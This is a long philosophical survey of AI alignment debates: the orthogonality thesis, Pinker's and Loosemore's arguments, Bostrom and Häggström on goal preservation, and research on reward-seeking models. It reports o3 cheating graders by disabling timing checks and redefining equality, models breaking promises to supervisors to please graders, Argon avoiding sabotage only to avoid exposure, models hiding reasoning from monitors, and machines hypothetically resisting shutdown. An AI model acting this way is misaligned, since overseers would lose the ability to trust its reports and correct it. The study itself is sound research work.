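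A model may rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks high. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that if their writing, such as an essay or translation, won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do their best, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they could have written better. Perhaps they did not treat the offer as real, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will pursue the imaginary outcomes it ranks high.

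### Whether abler models act more coherently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They split error into two parts. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the rest has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first is consistently wrong, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might be, while the second is erratic. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 100 per cent for the second.

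Hägele and colleagues measured how erratic models' errors were on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors were. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. In one family of models, the larger versions' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but as erratic or slightly more so on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but added that consistent errors could come to dominate if training rewards the wrong thing.

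*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure ignores how large the errors are. If the correct answer were 10, a model that answered 9.99 or 10.01 would count as completely incoherent, while a broken one that always answered 50 would count as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of long reasoning may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. In the discussion of the first post, the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a misleading word for their measure and that some of their writing had overstated what it meant for AI safety. They stood by the finding that errors become less consistent on longer tasks.

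So *The Hot Mess of AI* does not contradict the evidence that more capable models have fewer preference cycles. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still make different mistakes each time it pursues them.

Coherence also includes keeping to a goal over time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems on long tasks, describes models that lose track of earlier decisions or drift from their original goal, rather like Shallice's patients with their six jobs. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that models also drift from their usual character in long conversations, and comply more readily with harmful requests the further they drift. Developers now train for consistency directly, for example by teaching a model to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of a request changes. If models become more coherent, this training may explain the change as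 much as any gain in intelligence does.

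## The argument that a brilliant machine would not misunderstand its orders

Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), describes a common fear about AI. Engineers tell a powerful machine to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town because nobody told it to spare the people there. Another machine, told to make people happy, puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. Pinker thinks such stories contradict themselves, because a machine clever enough to do these things would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted it to.

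### Pinker's argument in four steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence is a "contraption of gadgets", software modules with knowledge of how to pursue various goals in various domains.
2. Goals are "extraneous" to intelligence, because being smart is different from wanting something.
3. Choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, and so is working out what a speaker means in context. Neither is an extra that engineers might forget to install.
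4. Therefore no machine could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and also wreck the world through elementary misunderstandings.

Pinker uses the second premise against a different fear, that a superintelligent machine would want to rule over people. He argues that intelligence comes with a drive to dominate in humans only because natural selection produced both, so a machine could have the intelligence without the drive. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ambition comes automatically with intelligence, but by the same reasoning, a machine could be intelligent without any concern for the people below the dam.

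The second and third premises are compatible if the third is only about abilities. But the ability to balance conflicting goals is useful only to a machine that has conflicting goals. In the dam calculation, the best action depended on how much weight the town's safety received, and a machine whose only goal is the water level gives it none. A machine that reads intentions well will know that the engineers want the town to stay dry, but it can know this without wanting it too. Pinker himself warns against confusing beliefs with desires.

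So the conclusion follows only if the machine also has the goal of doing what people mean. A machine with that goal and a good grasp of intentions would not flood the town by mistake. Pinker may take the goal for granted, since he expects engineers to design AI, like any other technology, to satisfy several conditions at once. But then the town's safety depends on whether the engineers give the machine the right goal, which its intelligence does not guarantee.

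The third premise could instead mean that a machine is intelligent only if it acts on what people mean. This would contradict the second premise by making one particular goal part of intelligence. It would also reduce the argument to a dispute about the word "intelligent", because the town would still flood if we refused to call the machine intelligent.

The first premise, that intelligence is a collection of gadgets, also undercuts the conclusion, because a collection can lack a particular gadget. Pinker says that computers may take on some human problems, such as recognising faces, and ignore others, such as charming a mate. He calls the AI systems of 2019 idiot savants. A machine that was brilliant at chemistry and hopeless at understanding requests would be another. The view that intelligence is mostly one general capacity supports his conclusion better, because a machine with enough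 of that capacity to rewire brains should also have enough to understand a sentence.

Pinker could reply that a machine would need nearly all the gadgets to take over the world. He argues that even a superintelligent system could do little without human cooperation, and a machine that kept misunderstanding people would struggle to get that cooperation. This is plausible for a machine that has to gain power, but not for one that already controls the floodgates, because opening them doesn't require understanding people. And a machine that understood people well enough to win their cooperation need not share their goals.

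### The nanny with a dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, had already made a more detailed version of the argument. The nanny is a superintelligent machine that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip by force. Its programmers protest that they didn't mean this and that a design error must have produced the plan. Loosemore points out that the story makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care".

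Loosemore thinks this answer would be incoherent. A superintelligent machine would know that some of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to stop long searches early. Yet the nanny never doubts its conclusion, even when the people who built it explain the mistake. He calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and argues that no intelligent system could follow it while knowing how often its reasoning fails.

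Whether the nanny is being incoherent depends on its goal. If the goal is happiness in the ordinary sense, and the machine has to work out what that involves, then the protest is excellent evidence that it has got happiness wrong, and ignoring the protest would be bad reasoning. But if the programmers defined happiness as a certain level of dopamine, the nanny can admit that it is fallible, recheck every step and agree that the programmers wanted something else, and still find nothing wrong with the plan, because the drip does raise dopamine.

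In a harmless example of this problem, the mathematician George Dantzig asked a computer to plan a diet that would make him feel full, and its menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. The computer had solved the problem correctly, but Dantzig had described it badly, so more doubt about the arithmetic would not have helped.

Loosemore's remedy is "checking code", a separate part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, had considered the same idea. He liked it but warned that a machine that tries to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. The two men are describing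 different designs. Loosemore's machine has a hard limit that rules out rewiring the programmers before asking them, while Yudkowsky's has a score to raise by any available means. Loosemore's design is safer, as long as the limit covers every harmful way of getting the programmers' approval.

In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that learned from photographs to treat smiling faces as a sign of happiness, and later filled the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in 2006 that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. It surely could, but the part of the machine that understands the world might be separate from the part that scores outcomes, which might still use the crude test it learned from the photographs. Hibbard and Loosemore find it absurd that a machine could understand the world so well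 and still score outcomes so crudely, but on the bundle view this is an ordinary possibility.

Loosemore's answer is to build machines without that division. He thinks the frightening stories assume a machine that reasons with explicit logical statements and has its goal written down as one of them. He prefers "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals would be spread through the system as knowledge is, so no single badly written goal could take over. His examples of such systems are the seven billion people then alive.

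He was largely right about the design. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and nobody writes their goals as a line of code. But people often know exactly what others want and act against it, so his example is poor evidence that minds of this kind are safe.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes whatever its user specifies more likely. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new rule prevents one disaster but leaves others possible. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all the values by which the wisher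 would judge the result.

The Outcome Pump has no mind and doesn't understand English, and some readers took the story as a prediction that AI would not understand people. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 rejecting this interpretation. He wrote that the story is about how complicated human values are, which matters because developers would have to get a machine to hold all of those values. He said he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people want.

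In 2013 Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Matthew Barnett quotes the main passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Bensinger argued that programmers have to write a machine's goals at the start, when they do not fully understand human values. The machine may later understand those values better than they do, but it will still act on the goals they wrote. They could tell it to adopt better goals once it is clever enough, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, with the same imperfect understanding.

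A system "cares" about what people want, in the sense that matters here, if that information determines what it does, whether or not it has feelings. Barnett also quotes a 2017 research agenda from MIRI, which notes that people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but have not given up contraception. The example shows that an intelligent creature can understand the process that shaped it without adopting its purpose. But evolution could not reward people for adopting its purposes, whereas developers can try to reward a machine for doing what they mean.

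### Barnett's challenge

Bensinger assumed that programmers would have to specify a machine's goals before it understood them. Language models instead learn a great deal about people in pretraining, before developers train them to follow instructions. Developers can therefore use that knowledge to shape a model's conduct, for instance by having one model judge another's answers. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 do before it could match people in science. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

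Barnett argues that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. He divides the problem of building a safe machine into two tasks. Developers need to specify which outcomes are good, in a form a machine can use, and make the machine pursue those outcomes. Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he claims that its researchers also expected specifying good outcomes to be hard. GPT-4 made that task look much easier, he says, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement roughly as sensible as an ordinary person's.

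The quotations he collected support his account of the history. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that extracting human preferences safely from a model of a person "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares later recalled that people had always thought an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, and that the hard part was making it care. His earlier statements and this recollection can both be true, because a machine could learn what people value without giving its makers a usable and reliable statement of it.

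It is less clear that GPT-4 had nearly solved the first task. A judge as good as an ordinary person is adequate for ordinary plans. But a very capable machine that tried to maximise the judge's approval would search through a huge number of plans, and might find the rare ones that the judge wrongly approves. A more thorough search therefore requires a more accurate judge. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky's story asked only for the judgements already in the wisher's head. That is a fair reading of the story, but human judgement might also fail against a strong enough search.

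Barnett later said that he had written the post carelessly. He restated his main point, which was that language models not only understand what users mean but usually do it. A model asked to help with a dinner does not normally behave like the broom. This point is stronger than the one about understanding because it concerns what models do. It is evidence against the prediction that a generally capable AI would follow instructions so literally that it caused a disaster.

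Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein offer an explanation for this in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025). The older arguments treated a machine's final goal almost as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would let humans survive. But a model that learns by imitating human text will probably acquire roughly human goals along with human ways of reasoning. Salib and Goldstein are not entirely reassured by this, since people compete for resources and sometimes fight over them.

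Salib and Goldstein also point out that training no longer relies on imitation alone. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, go through a further stage that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. AlphaZero, an AI system that mastered chess by playing against itself, learned in a similar way and developed strategies that people found strange. Salib and Goldstein suggest that rewarding results may pull a model's goals away from the human ones it learned by imitation. If they are right, reward training could make a model less inclined to do what people want even as it gets better at understanding them.

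### What o3 said about its own cheating

In 2016 an AI system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to score more points by going round in circles than it would have by finishing the race. It had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. Critics of Pinker's conclusion need a case in which a system knows what people want and does something else.

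METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 sometimes attacked the scoring system instead of solving the programming tasks it was given. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program searched the scoring software for the correct answer, returned that answer and disabled a step needed to time the work properly. In another task, o3 changed what "equal" meant so that its answer always matched the right one when the scoring software compared them.

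When METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the first task followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its behaviour was what the user wanted, so a few of the cases may have been misunderstandings.

A confession after the event is weak evidence about what o3 represented while it was working, because the question may have led it to reconsider. METR partly avoided this problem in a second experiment by stating the user's wishes in advance. It ran another task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3 planned to cheat. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 did so in 80 per cent of runs (16 of 20) with the original prompt, and in 95 per cent (19 of 20) when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The difference could be chance,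 so the instruction probably did not encourage cheating, but there is no sign that it reduced it.

METR also told o3 that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. This prompt was rather contrived, so o3 may not have treated it as real. METR considers the possibility that o3 treated the tasks as a game in which finding loopholes was part of the challenge. The plain request to use intended methods makes that less likely, though o3 could still have misjudged what the designer would accept.

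METR found cheating in only 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on a large set of software tasks, although its detection methods probably missed some cases. This supports Barnett's claim that models usually do what people mean. But cheating was more than 43 times as common on a smaller set of research tasks, where the model could read the whole scoring program, and on one of these o3 cheated in every run. Doing what the user wants is usually also the way to get a high score, so a model's behaviour reveals little about which of the two it is pursuing unless they conflict.

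Even in those cases, a model need not have a goal as definite as a high score. MIRI describes how OpenAI accidentally trained several models to write about goblins. During training, a scoring model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models being trained mentioned them more. OpenAI then trained further models on some of these answers, and those models picked up the habit too. None of them had to misunderstand a request or want a high score, because training had made such answers more likely. o3's cheating could be a more elaborate habit of the same sort.

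### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Changing what a model believes will be rewarded can help distinguish a habit from the pursuit of reward, because a mere habit should stay much the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried this on versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of reward training. None had received safety training.

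The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as academic papers and news articles. For one copy, the documents implied that the "grader", the automatic process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, the documents implied the reverse. Each copy then took a test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete the task without that tool. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

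| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 points |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 points |

The documents described the leadership's wishes to both copies, so ignorance of those wishes is unlikely to explain the results. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, whether that meant lying or being honest. It had broken its promise about as often before the researchers fine-tuned it, so the documents did not teach it to lie. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty was enough to make it keep its word.

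The researchers made the same comparison with harmless differences in coding style, such as two ways of writing a loop. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers generally grew during reward training, though the amount varied between tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and an invented European law, the balance changed much less. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

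*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late version of o3 plainly understands the request, but reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that a model can know what people want while something else controls its behaviour. They also fit Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that reward training can pull a model away from human goals. But they do not show how the released o3 behaved, because OpenAI gave it safety training first. They also do not show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

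### Whether testing would catch the problem

Pinker's second argument against the disaster stories is that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would not be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. This argument works well against misunderstandings. If a machine interpreted "happy" as "full of dopamine", testers would find out as soon as they asked about its plans.

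Testing works less well on a model that tries to please its graders, because it will behave well whenever it thinks it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues found versions of o3 that chose the user's side because, they said, graders would reward it. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes similar reasoning from Argon, a Google model, which decided against a form of sabotage because it would otherwise become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". One sentence is not enough to establish what usually governs Argon's behaviour, but a test that recorded only the decision would have missed the reason. Mowshowitz adds that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its conduct.

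Developers can look for such reasons in what a model writes while it works, as long as training does not teach it to leave them out. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may cheat less, but it may also learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses and, at worst, to omit its real reasons. METR could tell that o3 understood its users partly because o3 described its cheating frankly. Without such frankness, it is much harder to tell whether a model misunderstood its orders or disregarded them.

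### Which mistakes should become rarer

Pinker's conclusion holds for mistakes that come purely from misunderstanding. Predicting what people want is useful for almost any goal, and users quickly notice when a system misreads them, so developers have an incentive to improve this skill. Even if it lags behind a system's other abilities, they can test for it and train it. A machine is therefore becoming less likely to flood the town because it misjudged what its engineers wanted.

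Greater ability gives no similar reason to expect that a system will be motivated to do the right thing. It helps the system find out what its engineers want and what its grader rewards, but training determines which of these it acts on. METR thinks that more training to follow people's intentions, in more varied situations, might be enough to stop models from cheating on tasks that a computer can score. It warns that when a person or another model has to judge the work, a system could instead learn to convince the judge, and that good answers will be harder to tell from merely convincing ones as systems become more capable.

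## Whether a general intelligence would revise its own goals

A machine that puts its grader ahead of its users might still realise that its goal is wrong, as people sometimes do. A gambler, for example, can look back on what he has lived for and decide that it wasn't worth having. One might expect a machine far more intelligent than any person to be better at this. If so, machines would tend to correct their bad goals as they became more capable.

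### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that nobody should count on a general intelligence to revise its own goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point.

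The words "more or less" leave room for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory. A system also needs some processing power for a goal to influence its decisions. An intelligent machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might soon lose its intelligence if it could alter itself.

Bostrom's thesis uses "intelligence" in an instrumental sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner.

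The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but it does not depend on that view. Even if some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

A machine could have excellent common sense and a terrible final goal, so the good common sense of recent AI models is not evidence against the thesis. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a robotics paper, misreads the thesis as the claim that a superintelligence could lack common sense, and so counts these models as evidence against it.

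### Possible goals and likely ones

Bostrom adds in a footnote that nearly all these combinations are logically possible, though not necessarily easy to build. Almost any level of wealth can go with almost any taste in music, but this tells you little about what a particular millionaire listens to. Similarly, the thesis removes a reason to be confident that a system's goals will be safe, but it does not show that dangerous goals are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that training a system to be very good at finding ways to achieve goals does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare.

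*Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps. First, superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, both in theory, as versions of AIXI, and as physical machines. Second, if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one with any of a very wide range of goals. Third, the same is true of superintelligence, whether people build it directly or through other machines. All three steps concern what people could build, so they too leave open what developers are likely to end up with.

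*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that training will sometimes produce unintended goals but doubts that they will be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. In one experiment, a simple agent trained on a game with keys and chests kept collecting keys at the expense of opening chests. The paper argues that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. This is weak reassurance, since o3 could also explain that its cheating was not what its users wanted. The paper's better argument is that many of its examples of unintended goals involve very simple systems, and none comes close to a goal that would threaten humanity.

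### One word with two meanings

A common argument that AI could wipe out humanity uses the orthogonality thesis as a premise. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could bring about human extinction.

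Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, because people who expect to lose control of a superintelligence imagine something like a human mind but better at almost everything. The second is true of instrumental intelligence. In their view, the conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the two premises.

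If a defender uses one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises, one of the premises becomes doubtful. If both concern general intelligence, Müller and Cannon think the second is probably false. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them and act on the revised ones, so a greater intelligence of the same kind should be able to do the same. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is already superhuman at finding means to its goal, but it threatens nobody because it deals only with the board.

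To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside its "frame", the set of things it treats as relevant. People do this easily. An adult playing chess with a small child may lose on purpose so that they both enjoy the game, or stop because something more important comes up. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out which problem matters most and may give up a battle to win the war.

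The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess machine that reasons about more than chess. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and could not play at all if someone switched it off, so it tries to get more computing power and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason about its power supply would not also ask whether winning at chess is worth so much trouble.

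They make the same point with an imaginary, vastly improved AlphaGo. They list four thoughts that the machine can have under the usual argument and ten that it apparently cannot. The table paraphrases all four and some of the ten.

| Thoughts the machine can supposedly have | Thoughts it supposedly cannot have |
|---|---|
| Robbing a bank would pay for a bribe to my opponent. | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery. |
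| I cannot win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for my actions. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |

Müller and Cannon think the line between the two columns looks arbitrary. They allow that there may be intermediate kinds of intelligence, but doubt that any is both broad enough to threaten humanity and too narrow to question its own goals. They still think an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

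*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) also distinguishes pursuing a goal from questioning it, but assigns the questioning to wisdom instead of intelligence. This is mostly a difference in vocabulary, because a superb planner that never questions its goals is equally dangerous whether we say it lacks wisdom or part of general intelligence.

The charge of equivocation is less damaging than it first appears. The orthogonality thesis denies only that greater intelligence must lead to particular goals, so it is consistent with a machine reflecting on its goals. The argument for existential risk also requires only the possibility that people would lose control. This leaves Müller and Cannon's question of what the chess machine would conclude if it asked whether its goal was worth pursuing.

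### Judging a new goal by the old one

Müller and Cannon mention four ways a superintelligence might fail to correct its goals. Häggström (2021) discusses them one by one in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out by definition, since a superintelligence is better than people in virtually every area, including ethical reasoning.
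- It might be able to reflect but not do so. He leaves this open. People seem to step back from their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more, but the answer may depend on the machine's design.
- It might reflect but never revise its goals. He thinks this is what would usually happen.
- It might revise its goals but not act on the new ones. He rules this out too, because an AI's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve.

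His case for the third possibility uses an example that Bostrom made famous, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone asks it whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine needs some standard for "better", and it still has its original goal, so it will compare the choices by how many paperclips each would lead to. If keeping the goal would lead to a billion and switching to none, it will keep the goal, however long it thinks.

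Bostrom calls an agent's motive to keep its final goals unchanged "goal-content integrity". He includes it among the instrumental goals that would help with almost any final goal, along with staying in existence and acquiring resources. The motive applies only to final goals, so a machine built to make paperclips would readily switch to a better method of making them.

An agent may sometimes have reason to change even its final goals. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that can read the paperclip maker's goal in its code. It threatens to smash the paperclip maker, and every paperclip it comes across, unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker complies, the other machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker switches because doing so leads to more paperclips. In Bostrom's less dramatic cases, an agent might make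 keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. None of these agents changes its goal because it has discovered that the new one is more worthwhile.

Häggström answers the table of thoughts by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything people can, so all the thoughts are weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence makes some thoughts less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a clever machine is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

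One of the ten supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström points out that for a machine that cares only about Go, "utility" means games won. If killing everyone would leave the number of wins unchanged, its utility is zero, and the machine would be right to reject the thought. If we replace "negative utility" with "a great deal of suffering", the machine can agree that the statement is true, but it has no reason to care. So the line Müller and Cannon find arbitrary may separate what the machine knows from what moves it to act.

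### Whether the old goal stays fixed

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that rational agents must protect their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to pursue its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. This may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent deciding whether to abandon a goal still has that goal, and if it chooses whatever best serves its present goals, it will normally decide to keep it. The paper's argument has more force when goals change without a decision, as they may when developers retrain a model.

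Häggström's argument also works for a machine with several goals if their weights are fixed. In the earlier example, the dam operator put a weight of 0.6 on water level and preferred the safer action B to action A by 7.8 to 6.8. Changing that weight to 0.8 would lead the operator to prefer A, which is one point worse by the present weights. The operator therefore has a reason to keep the present weights, just as the paperclip maker has a reason to keep its goal.

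But if the operator has no settled weights, the question "which weights would serve my present goals best?" has no definite answer, and reflection might settle on 0.5 or 0.8. The operator might also make a vague goal more specific, as in Richardson's account of deliberation. Häggström's key assumption is therefore that the machine already has a definite standard for comparing outcomes.

People often seem to lack a fixed final goal. Bostrom suggests that we let our values drift partly because we don't know exactly what they are. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may also decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. Häggström doubts that people have final goals at all. He regards their search for a purpose in life as a symptom of confusion rather than superior intelligence, and says that the closest human equivalent of the paperclip maker may be a drug addict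 who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

His description of people may be right, but it also supports Müller and Cannon's argument. Humans are generally intelligent, so if they have no fixed final goal, general intelligence does not require one. Some machines may also lack a fixed final goal. When language models choose between conflicting goals, their choices vary with the wording of the question, which would be surprising if a single fixed standard determined each model's choices.

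The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why an AI whose goal was to make paperclips could not recognise that preserving ecosystems was more worthwhile, and switch. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal must always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

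Even if an agent's goals can change through reflection, they won't necessarily improve. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström picturing an agent's goals as moving through a space of possible goals until they settle. The orthogonality thesis suggests that they could settle almost anywhere. On the most hopeful view, every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up with the same moral goal. There could also be a moderate number of goals where agents settle, some good and some terrible, and developers would then need to start the machine near a good one.

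### If there are moral truths to find

It would make sense for intelligent agents to settle on the same goals if there were moral truths for all of them to discover. Häggström lists three conditions for this: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them moves the agent to act on them (moral internalism). He calls the combination a "tall order" but does not rule it out, and he accepts that most of his argument would fail if all three conditions held.

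Realism and internalism both have substantial support. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were more divided on internalism, with 41 per cent for it and 45 per cent against.

Some internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Dung considers the strongest version of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The usual objection is that an amoralist could give excellent ethical advice, or even teach moral philosophy, and feel no inclination to behave well. Strong internalists can accept that such people exist but say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong is not making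 a genuine moral judgement, because the judgement lacks its usual effect on motivation.

A strong internalist could also say that a machine makes no genuine moral judgement if it explains perfectly why killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. This view restricts what counts as a moral judgement, but it doesn't predict what an intelligent machine will do, so Dung's reply is convincing against it. To rule out such a machine, an internalist would also have to claim that sufficient intelligence produces genuine moral judgements, including the motivation to act on them. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis dispute that claim.

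A machine that acted on moral truths might still be dangerous to humanity. Häggström cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A machine following that morality would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure, and human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement.

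### Learning ethics along with everything else

A machine might acquire good goals while becoming intelligent, and so not need to discover them later. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) explores the idea that learning about the world and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. If they do, it would be hard to remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems.

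Much of Railton's evidence concerns children. An infant has to predict what the people around her will do, which pushes her to represent their aims and beliefs as well as her own. She also has to trust her senses and the adults who look after her before she has any proof that they are reliable, since otherwise she could learn nothing. In their second year, children spontaneously help strangers who are struggling with a task. By three or four, they question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. He argues that the same general learning abilities produce both their knowledge of people and their moral sense, without an inborn moral module. Brain imaging gives this some support, because moral judgement relies on a network that also serves memory, imagining the future and working out what others think.

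Railton also informally polled his students in class about runaway trolleys. In one story, a trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can stop it only by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and die. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth person will see the wave, step onto the track and die. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the students said not to beckon, while 70 to 90 per cent said to wave. Most would also trust a roommate less for having beckoned, but not for having waved. Railton suggests that the students were asking what kind of person would do such a thing, using their general understanding of people. He treats the polls as only suggestive.

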